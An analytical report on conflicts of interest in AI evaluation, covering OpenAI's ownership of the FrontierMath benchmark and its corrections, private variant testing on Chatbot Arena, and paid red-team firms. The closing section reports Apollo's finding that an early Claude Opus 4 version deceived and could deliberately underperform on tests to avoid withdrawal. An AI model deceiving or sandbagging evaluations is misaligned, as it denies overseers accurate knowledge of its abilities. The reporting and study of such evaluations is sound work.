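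OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, which make up Tiers 1–3. Epoch AI described the other terms after the arrangement had become controversial. OpenAI would receive all the problem statements, and all the solutions except those to 50 held-out problems. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it couldn't share the questions and answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that the company was involved.

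Under these published terms, OpenAI has no right to approve scores, so it can't stop Epoch AI from reporting that a rival did better. But its control over who sees the problems still affects corrections, because people can't report mistakes in questions they haven't read.

OpenAI also commissioned harder problems, and Tier 4 followed. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports what OpenAI had access to at the time of that test, excluding the public samples. OpenAI had all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with solutions, but had not seen the other 20.

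### How the funding became public

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. It had asked OpenAI beforehand for permission to disclose OpenAI's role, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its model o3 on December 20. OpenAI said o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI acknowledged the connection the same day, in a footnote to the fifth version of its paper. Epoch AI thanked OpenAI there for its "support in creating the benchmark", but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the solutions.

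More than 60 mathematicians helped write FrontierMath's problems. They signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most reportedly believed that only Epoch AI would use them. A contractor complained on LessWrong that contributors had not known of OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. According to Fortune (2025), he also said that OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train its models on the problems.

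The contract only partly explains Epoch AI's silence about the funding. In its later statement, Epoch AI said the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It had told some contributors but not others. It promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose such arrangements publicly without waiting for complaints.

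OpenAI's control over disclosure gave it the power to delay, and it delayed information about the test rather than a finding. During those weeks, a mathematician who objected to working for OpenAI couldn't have known there was a reason to object, and a rival couldn't have asked for equal access to the problems.

### The o3 score

Besiroglu wrote that the held-out set allowed Epoch AI to verify results independently, but the set was still unfinished. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's figure, but Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the held-out problems. OpenAI had therefore announced a record on a test it owned before anyone outside the company could check the result.

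In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%. A TechCrunch report, republished by BusinessGhana, gives several innocent explanations for the gap between this score and OpenAI's 25%. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a great deal of computing on each problem. OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December that matched Epoch AI's. The two organisations also used different software around the model and different sets of problems, 180 for OpenAI and 290 for Epoch AI.

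The models were also different. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a separate reasoning benchmark, says the released o3 differs from the preview it tested in December 2024. The preview scored 76% on that benchmark with limited computing power and 88% without the limit, so computing power alone could change a score considerably.

The released model's low score suggests that OpenAI didn't cheat, at least with that model, although the gap is sometimes taken as a sign that it did. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch AI's test, and a model that had memorised them would be very unlikely to score only 10%. OpenAI also reportedly denied using FrontierMath data to guide o3's development in any way.

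The episode also counts in Epoch AI's favour, because Epoch published a figure less than half as high as the one its funder had advertised. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI saw the result first or argued about it, but if OpenAI objected, it didn't stop Epoch from publishing.

### What the held-out problems can show

If OpenAI's access to solutions helped its models, they should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on comparable problems whose solutions it lacks. Epoch AI has published this comparison for several of these models. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures below come from its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the GPT-5 Pro figures from its *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

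| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch AI held them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, two runs combined | 11% of 28 | 25% of 20 |

The first row shows the pattern an unfair advantage would produce, and the other three show the opposite. Epoch AI says neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant, and it said the GPT-5.2 Pro result showed "no evidence of over-fitting".

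Both statements are correct, but the samples are too small to be very reassuring. On Tiers 1–3, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the figures are compatible with OpenAI having no advantage or one of more than 20 points. If its true advantage were 10 points, a comparison of this size would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time.

The Tier 4 samples are smaller still. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 problems OpenAI had and 11 of the 20 it didn't. If the solutions made no difference and the two groups were equally hard, chance would produce a split at least that unlikely about 7% of the time, close to the usual 5% threshold for significance. The other two Tier 4 results show a similar pattern, but they add less evidence than independent tests would because they come from the same 48 problems and related models.

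The held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier than the others. That could hide any advantage OpenAI gained from having access to the others, because its models would have done better on the held-out problems anyway. Epoch AI could check this by publishing the same split for models from rivals, which had no access to either group. If Anthropic's models also did much better on the held-out problems, the difference in difficulty would probably explain OpenAI's results. The three reports give the split only for OpenAI's models.

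Another weakness of the comparison on Tiers 1–3 is that OpenAI has the statements of the held-out problems and could in principle have hired mathematicians to solve them. There is no sign that it did, but the comparison can only detect an advantage from having Epoch AI's solutions. The 20 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI has never seen provide a cleaner test.

### Two corrections in January 2026

Epoch AI made the first well-documented corrections to FrontierMath after its testing of GPT-5.2 Pro revealed faults in two Tier 4 problems. The changelog for the benchmark's old version describes how Epoch dealt with each one.

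In one case the grader was at fault, so Epoch AI re-marked the models' earlier answers. Five models or settings gained the point, all of them OpenAI's. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, so Epoch AI corrected it and gave it to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and another setting of GPT-5.2 solved it. The tier has 48 problems, so each is worth about two percentage points.

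Only OpenAI gained from the changes, but Epoch AI applied the same rule to OpenAI's competitors, and there is no record that OpenAI asked for either change. The strongest model is the one most likely to give a correct answer that the answer key marks as wrong. If evaluators find errors by looking into such disagreements, they will tend to fix the ones that hurt whichever company is ahead. In January that was OpenAI, which also owned most of the benchmark.

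Readers can at least see this in Epoch AI's changelog, whereas developers' own announcements can be much less informative. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a comparison in which the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was back up to 83% the next day. The score of OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol went from 83% to 80.5% and back. OpenAI had earlier told the magazine that it always verifies its evaluations before publication and that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal.

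### The large correction in June 2026

The January faults were part of a much larger problem. On May 11, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark. It thought most of the flags were right and promised new scores after a thorough human review. A month later it released version 2. Of the original 350 problems, Epoch AI corrected 123 and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

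It isn't clear who first noticed the errors. Epoch AI had known about individual faults for some time, and according to systems-analysis.ru, a wiki, a second review of 35 problems for the original technical report had already found wrong answers and missing assumptions. The earliest public notice of errors on this scale is Epoch AI's own, but it doesn't explain what prompted the review behind it. Some second-hand accounts credit OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with finding the errors, but neither the May notice nor the June changelog names a model, so this is unconfirmed.

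OpenAI almost certainly paid for the audit. Epoch AI's *Funders*, a list of its donors and clients, includes a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 projects with OpenAI. It gives no price and doesn't explicitly connect the project to version 2, though the name and year make another interpretation unlikely. The June changelog lists no funder for the audit. The benchmark's own page discloses that OpenAI funded its development, but not who funded its correction.

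The public record is consistent with two accounts of who spotted the errors. OpenAI may have found them using its access to the problems and then hired Epoch AI to fix them, which would make this a clear case of a developer using a private correction channel. Or Epoch AI may have found them and asked OpenAI, the benchmark's owner, to pay for repairs.

Epoch AI presents the changes as its own decisions, following its human review. Its changelog doesn't name the reviewers, give a reason for each change, or record whether OpenAI commented on any of the changes. In January, Epoch AI explained two corrections individually and named the models that gained. In June, it reported 147 changes as four totals. Describing the problems in detail would have spoiled the test, but Epoch AI could have reported how many points each model gained from the corrections.

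A rival could have started the same process only for the public problems. An outside reader noticed that a formula in one of the published samples made no sense, and the problem's author thanked the reader and acknowledged the mistake. For the rest, a rival would have needed OpenAI's written permission to see the questions and answers. When Epoch AI tests a rival's model through the rival's own servers, those servers process the questions. But a company that searched its logs for them would breach the secrecy of the test, and it still wouldn't find the reference answers.

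*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) shows how much auditors can find when they can read both questions and answers. Experts examined 152 apparent failures by leading models on three benchmarks drawn from public sources, and attributed 148 to the benchmark or its grader and four to the models. Without the same access, rivals who suspected similar errors in FrontierMath could have complained about low scores but couldn't have pointed to a faulty problem.

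### Whether the correction favoured OpenAI

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that version 2 raised scores across the board but left the rankings similar. An even-handed correction of this benchmark should have those effects.

Suppose a share *b* of the problems have reference answers so wrong that no correct solution can match them, and that a model can solve a share *p* of all the problems. If the errors are spread evenly, its measured score will be

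*p* × (1 − *b*).

With *b* at 40%, a model that can solve 80% of the problems scores 48%, and one that can solve 70% scores 42%. Correcting every error brings them to 80% and 70%. Both scores rise and the order stays the same, but the gap grows from 6 points to 10. The errors had been compressing the differences between models, so the correction helped the strongest most. (Some of FrontierMath's errors were probably milder than this, since a model can sometimes guess what the author meant.)

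Nearly all errors of this kind lower scores, because a model is unlikely to match a wrong reference answer by accident when that answer is a long number or a complicated expression. The usual worry about one-sided correction is therefore less serious here than it would be for a written judgement. The ranking could still be tilted if errors were fixed on problems that OpenAI's models can solve but missed on problems that only a rival's models can solve.

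That could happen without anyone intending it. An AI reviewer will find it easiest to spot a wrong answer to a problem it can solve. If OpenAI's model did the flagging, it might have missed errors that lowered Anthropic's or Google's scores. Human reviewers could remove false alarms, but they would catch missed errors only if they also checked problems the AI had passed. The share of problems found to have errors rose from about a third in May to 42% in June, which suggests that the review went beyond the original flags.

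The physics audit gives an idea of how large such effects can be. On its set of expert-written questions, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 47.3% and 47.0% before the audit, and 78.7% and 75.7% after it. The gap grew from about 0.3 points to 3 points, possibly because the errors had hidden a real difference in ability. It is therefore only weak evidence of favouritism if one model gains more than another from corrections.

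After FrontierMath was corrected, a rival of OpenAI took the top place. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%. If OpenAI had wanted to use the audit to protect its position, it failed. The audit may still have helped OpenAI by a smaller amount, since Fable 5 might have led by 15 points after an even correction, but there is no evidence that it did.

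Epoch AI could use its own records to test whether OpenAI's access steered the audit. If it did, reviewers should have found errors more often in problems whose solutions OpenAI had than in those Epoch AI held out. The published totals are a poor substitute for that comparison. They show errors in 43% of problems in Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI had most of the solutions, and 38% in Tier 4, where it had fewer, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

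The old errors in the reference answers offer another check for memorisation. A model that had memorised the solutions would sometimes have given an answer that later turned out to be wrong. A model can also make the same mistake as the problem's author, but without memorisation, OpenAI's models shouldn't match the wrong answers much more often than equally strong rivals do.

OpenAI had a correction channel that no rival had, and the correction it paid for almost certainly made the benchmark more accurate for everyone. The arrangement was still unfair because only OpenAI could have started the process. If the errors had hurt Anthropic more than OpenAI, Anthropic would have had no way to find out, and OpenAI would have had little reason to pay for an audit.

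### Other developers pay Epoch AI too

OpenAI is one of several developers on Epoch AI's client list. Google DeepMind paid for model evaluations in 2025 and another project in 2026, xAI for evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic for a small pilot of a new benchmark in 2024. Epoch AI says most of its money comes from grants and donations, including $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. It doesn't publish what the developers paid, and may leave out contracts below $30,000. Its diversified investment portfolio includes semiconductor and AI stocks.

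Epoch AI's policy is to ask, before accepting a project, whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. Its *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, states that Epoch AI kept editorial control. xAI paid for the evaluation of its model Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI says it signed no confidentiality agreement with xAI and would have published the results whatever they were.

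The Grok 4 evaluation is a small test of that promise. Epoch AI followed xAI's advice on how much text the model could produce per request, so the client influenced the set-up. But on Tier 4, network errors interrupted 8 of the 48 attempts, and Epoch AI sent them straight to the grader, which generally marks such attempts wrong. The published score was 2%. When Epoch AI later had similar trouble with a model from DeepSeek, which isn't on its client list, it took a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3 and retried each one until it finished. Epoch AI had been in more of a hurry with Grok 4, but the difference in treatment still suggests that it wasn't bending its rules for a paying customer.

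Google, xAI and Anthropic paid for evaluations, and none of these contracts is known to have given them access to the private problems. OpenAI had that access because it bought the problems themselves. The advantage that mattered in 2026 therefore came from ownership and the access it brought, which a rival couldn't have obtained just by paying Epoch AI for a test.

Epoch AI has since built a benchmark with no secret solutions for a funder to own. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham explains that it consists of 68 public problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Mathematicians have translated them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The translations may still contain errors, but anyone can read them and report one.

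## Chatbot Arena: private tests and unpublished scores

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by popular vote, so it has no answer key for a developer to own or dispute. In 2025, critics accused it of letting a few developers test many unreleased versions in private and publish only the best score. A developer with that option doesn't need to contest a low score, because the public never sees it.

The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its founders turned it into a company called LMArena in 2025 and shortened the name to Arena in early 2026.

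### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site calls this a battle. Its software turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports and online gaming. Each AI model has a strength, and if A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, A should win a share

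*a* / (*a* + *b*)

of their battles. With strengths of 3 and 1, A should win 75%. The software looks for the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can compare two models that have never met, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them. It then converts the strengths to points on a scale like the one for chess ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of battles, and a lead of 20 points about 53%.

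These scores are estimates. After *n* votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of roughly 347/√*n* points, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

Developers can also enter models they haven't released, under code names. LMArena tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for example, as "Nano-Banana". Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, sets out the current rules. Arena tests an unreleased model until it has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the developer the result privately and removes the model from the site.

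### Why withdrawing works like an appeal

A developer that can withdraw a model and enter another version can get rid of a bad score without giving a reason, and nobody has to decide whether the score was accurate. Similarly, companies in METR's pilot could exit silently, and companies that shop around for the best credit rating do something similar.

This selective disclosure can raise a developer's score more than winning complaints does. In the earlier example, where scores started 5 points too high or too low, developer A gained 1.75 points on average from its complaints. If A instead makes no complaints but takes two tests and publishes the better score, that score is 5 points too low a quarter of the time, when both tests come out low, and 5 points too high otherwise. A then gains 2.5 points on average.

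Arena reasonably argues that the unpublished scores belong to models nobody can use yet. Customers lose little by not seeing them. Once Arena starts testing a publicly available model, it won't stop the test, and it publishes the score. Private testing therefore matters only if it affects the scores of models that developers later release. It could do this by letting a developer pick a lucky result, or by helping the developer find or build a version that voters like.

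### The 27 private models before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published in April 2025, argued that both were happening. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. This gave them a motive to criticise it, but they also had data that most critics lack, because Cohere receives the questions that visitors put to its models.

To count private tests, the researchers collected a sample of battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google, one to the startup Reka and none to university laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate image leaderboard, for a total of 43.

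Models sometimes misidentify their maker, so these counts are approximate. The sample also covered the weeks before Meta released its Llama 4 models, when the company was probably testing more than usual. But the platform confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release, and it didn't dispute the number 27 in its reply to the paper. One of the Llama 4 models, Maverick, took second place that April with a version Meta had tuned for conversation, which differed slightly from the public one.

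The researchers then tried private testing themselves. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the platform they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Given the margins of error, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. That gap is less likely to be due to chance, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

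### How much the best of 27 is worth

Suppose a developer tests *k* equally good variants, each with a standard error of *s* points, and publishes the best score. On average that score will be too high by

*c*(*k*) × *s*,

where *c*(*k*) is the expected largest of *k* random draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 1,200 votes per variant, the best of 27 will be about 20 points too high. Most of the gain comes early. Ten variants already give 15 of the 20 points, so a cap on private tests would have to be very low to make much difference.

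New votes reduce the error because the chosen variant was lucky only in the votes that led the developer to choose it. If the platform discards those votes and starts again when the model comes out, the expected error is zero from the start. If it keeps them, the error shrinks in proportion to their share of the total, to 10 points after 1,200 new votes and 2 points after 10,800. In that case, the error is largest at launch, when the developer is announcing the model's place on the leaderboard and journalists are writing about it.

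New votes don't remove the whole advantage if the variants differ in quality. Suppose their true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, and the best of 27 will on average score 28 points above the developer's average variant. About half of that lead is luck and disappears with new votes, but the other 14 points remain because voters do prefer this variant. A rival with equally good models but only one test would have to choose which to enter without comparing scores, and would end up 14 points behind on average.

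Whether those 14 points are unfair depends on what one thinks the leaderboard measures. If customers want what voters prefer, private testing has helped the developer release a better product. But Arena's visitors tend to be programmers and like puzzles. If the developer has found the variant that suits them best, readers may mistake it for a more capable model.

### Data access and removed models

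A private test also gives the developer data. Developers that run their own models can keep every question visitors send to them, while those whose models run on someone else's servers could ask LMArena for only 20% of the data from their battles. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. Private variants increase a developer's share. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the site's questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

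These questions are useful because visitors repeat them. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how much Arena data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with different amounts of it. They compared each copy's answers with those of a small Llama model on 500 questions from ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. On a general knowledge test, the two copies trained on Arena data did slightly worse than the one trained without it.

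The researchers also found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing in battles without any announcement, while the platform officially listed only 47 models as retired. Counting both announced and unannounced removals, 80% of proprietary models had been removed, compared with 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones. A removed model keeps a score based on old questions, but the mix of questions changes over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 24% to 44% between April 2023 and January 2025. In a simulation with four imaginary models, removing one of them halfway through changed the final order. Removals could therefore distort the ranking, though the simulation doesn't show that this happened on Chatbot Arena.

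### The platform's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* conceded some of these points and disputed others.

| Criticism | LMArena's reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A few developers had private testing under an unstated policy | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed | LMArena agreed to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants; whether smaller developers had known is unresolved |
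| Private testing can add 100 points | That came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores; the real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades | Both sides accept that there is an initial effect, but dispute its size |
| Identical models got different scores | The margins of error overlap | LMArena is right that chance could explain the gap, but a developer can still keep the luckier score |
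| Large developers get more battles | The site shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users | LMArena acknowledges the practice; its fairness is unresolved |
| Open-source models make up only 8.8% of the leaderboard | The figure is 40.9% with open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma | Mostly a difference in definition |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The test used fixed questions and an AI judge, with no human votes | The effect on human votes remains unmeasured |
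| The platform removed 205 models without notice | No rebuttal | LMArena promised to mark retired models |

LMArena was right to object to the 100-point figure. The revised paper is inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. By the formula above, a 100-point gain from ten variants requires a standard deviation of 65 points, which seems far too high for versions of one model. LMArena's own estimate is more plausible. If it means 3,000 votes for each of 50 equally good variants, the formula gives an error of 14 points, close to LMArena's 11. But even 11 points can move a model a few places, since four models fell within the 17 points between Cohere's identical copies.

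The researchers also made their claim about training data more precise. The earlier abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported the 112% improvement on "the arena distribution". The abstract of the version for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, reports it on ArenaHard, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. ArenaHard's rankings of models closely match those from human votes, but a model trained on Arena data might do better with the AI judge than with people.

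LMArena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI had tested. This is good evidence that a smaller developer could get private tests if it asked, but weaker evidence that smaller developers knew they could ask, because the researchers say Cohere had never tested a private variant before their experiments began.

### What changed in the rules

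A mid-2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* includes the promised sentence allowing every developer to test multiple variants. It also announces a public list of retired models from June 15 of that year. A rival with a legitimate complaint about variant testing or model retirement thus obtained a change that applied to everyone, but it had to publish a long paper to get it.

The rules on selection also improved. Previously, a model tested in private could go on the leaderboard once it had 2,000 votes, even if they all dated from before its release. LMArena first proposed to mark such scores as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, which would have exempted Google's ten. By April 2026, Arena was marking the score of every model tested anonymously as preliminary until it had "enough fresh votes". Arena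 doesn't say how many are enough, or whether the old votes still count afterwards.

Arena also allows developers to publish a score shortly before a model's release if they confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it has been tested again. A case like Maverick's would now break these rules.

The researchers had also asked the platform to stop developers from withdrawing scores, set a limit on private variants and publish how many each developer had tested. The April 2026 rules still allow withdrawal and set no fixed limit. They also don't require anyone to publish the number of private tests, so readers can't tell whether a new model was a developer's only attempt or the best of 27 variants.

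The rules have become weaker on one point, the release of voting data. In mid-2025 LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that others could reproduce it. In its April 2026 policy, it promises only "a fraction of the data". The scoring software is public, though, and Arena has kept a log of changes to its method since July 2025.

### From grants to $100 million in revenue

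The platform doesn't seem to have had a paid evaluation service when Meta was testing its 27 models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in April that the platform's early money had come from grants and donations, with sources including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Google's data science site Kaggle and the computing company Together. LMArena wrote around the same time that it hadn't fully worked out its business model. Google was a donor and a frequent tester, but SiliconANGLE doesn't name Meta, which tested most, as a donor.

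LMArena raised $100 million in May 2025 and launched a paid service in September. Its *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* announced another $150 million in January 2026, from investors including Felicis, the University of California and Andreessen Horowitz. By June, revenue was running at $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) puts the company's value at $3.1 billion in October.

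Much of this revenue comes from companies on the leaderboard. Chowdhry (2026), in *LMArena*, names OpenAI, Google and xAI as users of Arena's evaluations. In the description of its podcast episode *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry*, TechCrunch calls the ranked companies Arena's "backers" and asks whether taking money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a conflict of interest. The investors named in the 2026 announcements are mostly venture capital firms, so Arena's more important financial tie is probably to its customers.

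LMArena's *AI Evaluations*, which introduced the paid service, promises to evaluate all publicly released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". The company has a reputation to protect, and there is no evidence that it has changed a score for a paying customer.

But the promise is about how Arena scores models, and a paying developer could gain an advantage before scoring starts by testing more variants, picking a better one and collecting more conversations to learn from. Arena could then treat every vote identically and still rank its customers higher than it would have without the service.

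### Whether private testing was for sale

Nobody has shown that a developer paid for private testing before September 2025. The original complaint was about privileged access. Officially, any developer could test privately, but a few large companies did most of the private testing. They had more models to test and may also have known more about what the platform would allow.

Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, reports that developers can now pay LMArena to test unreleased versions of their models privately, at prices that depend on the number of battles, votes and prompts they use. LMArena also offers customers guaranteed delivery times and flexible prices for nonprofits and developers of open-weight models.

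It is unclear how much private testing a developer can still get without paying. The April 2026 policy allows everyone to test multiple variants, "subject to our system's constraints", and doesn't mention prices. Capacity is limited because each test uses up votes, every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only. If capacity runs short, a customer with a guaranteed delivery date will presumably go ahead of a developer that pays nothing. The number of tests a developer gets would then depend on money, even though all developers have the same formal right to test.

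Arena has the records to settle this. For each released model, it could publish how many private variants the developer tested, whether the developer paid for those tests, and separate scores from votes cast before and after release. If developers are picking lucky results, scores should fall after release, and fall most for those that tested the most variants. Comparing paying and non-paying developers would show whether customers get more attempts. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* counts more than 300 pre-release tests, which should be enough for at least a rough answer.

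### Design Arena

Other leaderboards have the same conflict. Design Arena, a separate company, also ranks AI models by users' votes. According to Sacra's *Design Arena*, the company had about ten employees and 5.3 million users in August 2026, and most of its revenue came from a small number of large customers. The leading developers pay it for private evaluations, user preference data, diagnostic analysis and benchmarking on the day they launch a model.

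With so few customers, Design Arena may find it harder than Arena to refuse a request from one of them. Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest* argues that the business works only if these paid services stay separate from how the site distributes prompts, collects votes and calculates scores. This is an analyst's view of what the company needs to do, and doesn't show that it has rules to enforce the separation. Rivals can at least learn from Arena's published policy that a developer can test several versions and withdraw the ones that do badly. Sacra doesn't say whether Design Arena's customers can do the same in their private evaluations.

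## Red-team firms whose findings appear in the developer's report

A developer that hires a red-team firm usually publishes the firm's findings itself, whereas Arena publishes its own leaderboard. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. With AI models, this means trying to make the model help with a crime, break its rules or deceive the people it works for. The developer summarises the results in its system card, the report it publishes with a new model on the model's abilities, risks and tests.

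The leading developers often hire the same firms. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired Irregular, a startup, to look for ways their models could help someone commit fraud or a cyberattack, and to suggest safeguards. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, also helps all three test their models before release, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). A firm that sells advice as well as tests has some interest in finding that its advice worked. METR, by contrast, accepts free credits from developers but no payment.

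AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* distinguishes red-teaming from model evaluation. A red team may be a few experts who each spend about ten hours trying whatever attacks look promising, while a model evaluation is a partly automated set of tests that specialists have spent some 10,000 hours developing. A red team often describes its findings in words, which a developer can soften more easily than the number an evaluation usually produces.

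### From the contract to the system card

Developers and firms seldom publish their contracts, but they have said enough about the work to show roughly who controls each stage.

The developer decides whether to hire an outside firm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that OpenAI's safety framework promises outside testing only if the company judges that a release warrants it. The developer also chooses the firm, what it tests and which version of the model it receives. Submitting an early version gives the developer time to repair the model, but also lets it call the findings out of date later. Findings on the finished version describe what customers will get, but they arrive when the launch is hard to stop. Until recently, outsiders often tested the final version shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary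 for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which specialises in testing whether models deceive their developers, considers that too late.

The firm then tests the model and writes a private report. It has the most control over the wording at this stage, although the developer can presumably comment on drafts. The people who carried out the attacks may have no say afterwards. Kahn reports that participants in Gray Swan's private tests sign nondisclosure agreements, so they couldn't publicly object to a misleading summary of their work.

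Next, the developer decides what to fix and how long to take. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. The delay is sensible for a security flaw, because publishing it early would help attackers. But the public may first hear of the problem when the developer can describe it as solved.

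After the fixes, the developer can ask the firm to test the model again, run its own tests, or do neither. It then writes the system card and decides which findings to include, how much of the firm's language to quote, what to say alongside it, and when to publish. Rivals and critics see nothing before then. A firm that disagrees with the summary can say so only if its contract allows it to publish.

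### Who pays for the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026), the best attempt to map this market, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 external ones, or a little over two per card.

The same few outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive funding from developers they help to evaluate. The funding comes from a small group of foundations, companies and governments, and is more concentrated than it would be if allocated at random. *Frontier AI Auditing* also describes a small field of a few specialised private evaluators, such as Apollo and Irregular, and a few government agencies. Losing a large developer as a client would be expensive for a red-team firm because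 there are so few to sell to.

The study counts only what developers and evaluators disclose. If a developer hired a firm and left the results out of its system card, the test isn't among the 519. An undisclosed fee looks the same as no fee, so the true number of developer-funded evaluators is probably higher. Including the missing tests could raise or lower the 68%, because developers can leave out internal tests too. The figures also can't show whether paid firms are more willing to change their findings, since that would require comparing their private reports with the published summaries.

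Evaluators disclose little about payment. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered nine subjects. The lowest average, 0.15, was for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Only three reports scored above zero, one from Cohere and two from Google, and all seven by outside evaluators scored zero. Three of those seven were by METR, so a zero doesn't imply that anyone was hiding a payment, but a reader of those reports alone couldn't have told METR from a paid contractor.

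### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for deception and sabotage. Apollo concluded, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally." Anthropic published this advice in the system card that May, at the end of a summary in Apollo's words, and followed it with its own commentary, which differs considerably in emphasis.

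| Subject | Apollo, on the early version | Anthropic, in the same chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | More than in any other leading model it had studied | No version it tested showed significant signs of systematic deception or coherent hidden goals |
| Deliberately doing badly on tests | Capable of it, when good results would lead to its withdrawal | Little evidence of it in any version |
| Severity | Not capable enough to cause a catastrophe while scheming | Concerning behaviour in many respects, but no major new risk |
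| Cause | None given | Mostly excessive obedience to harmful instructions, which Anthropic hadn't yet fixed |
| Release | Advised against it | Believed the final version behaved roughly like other released models |

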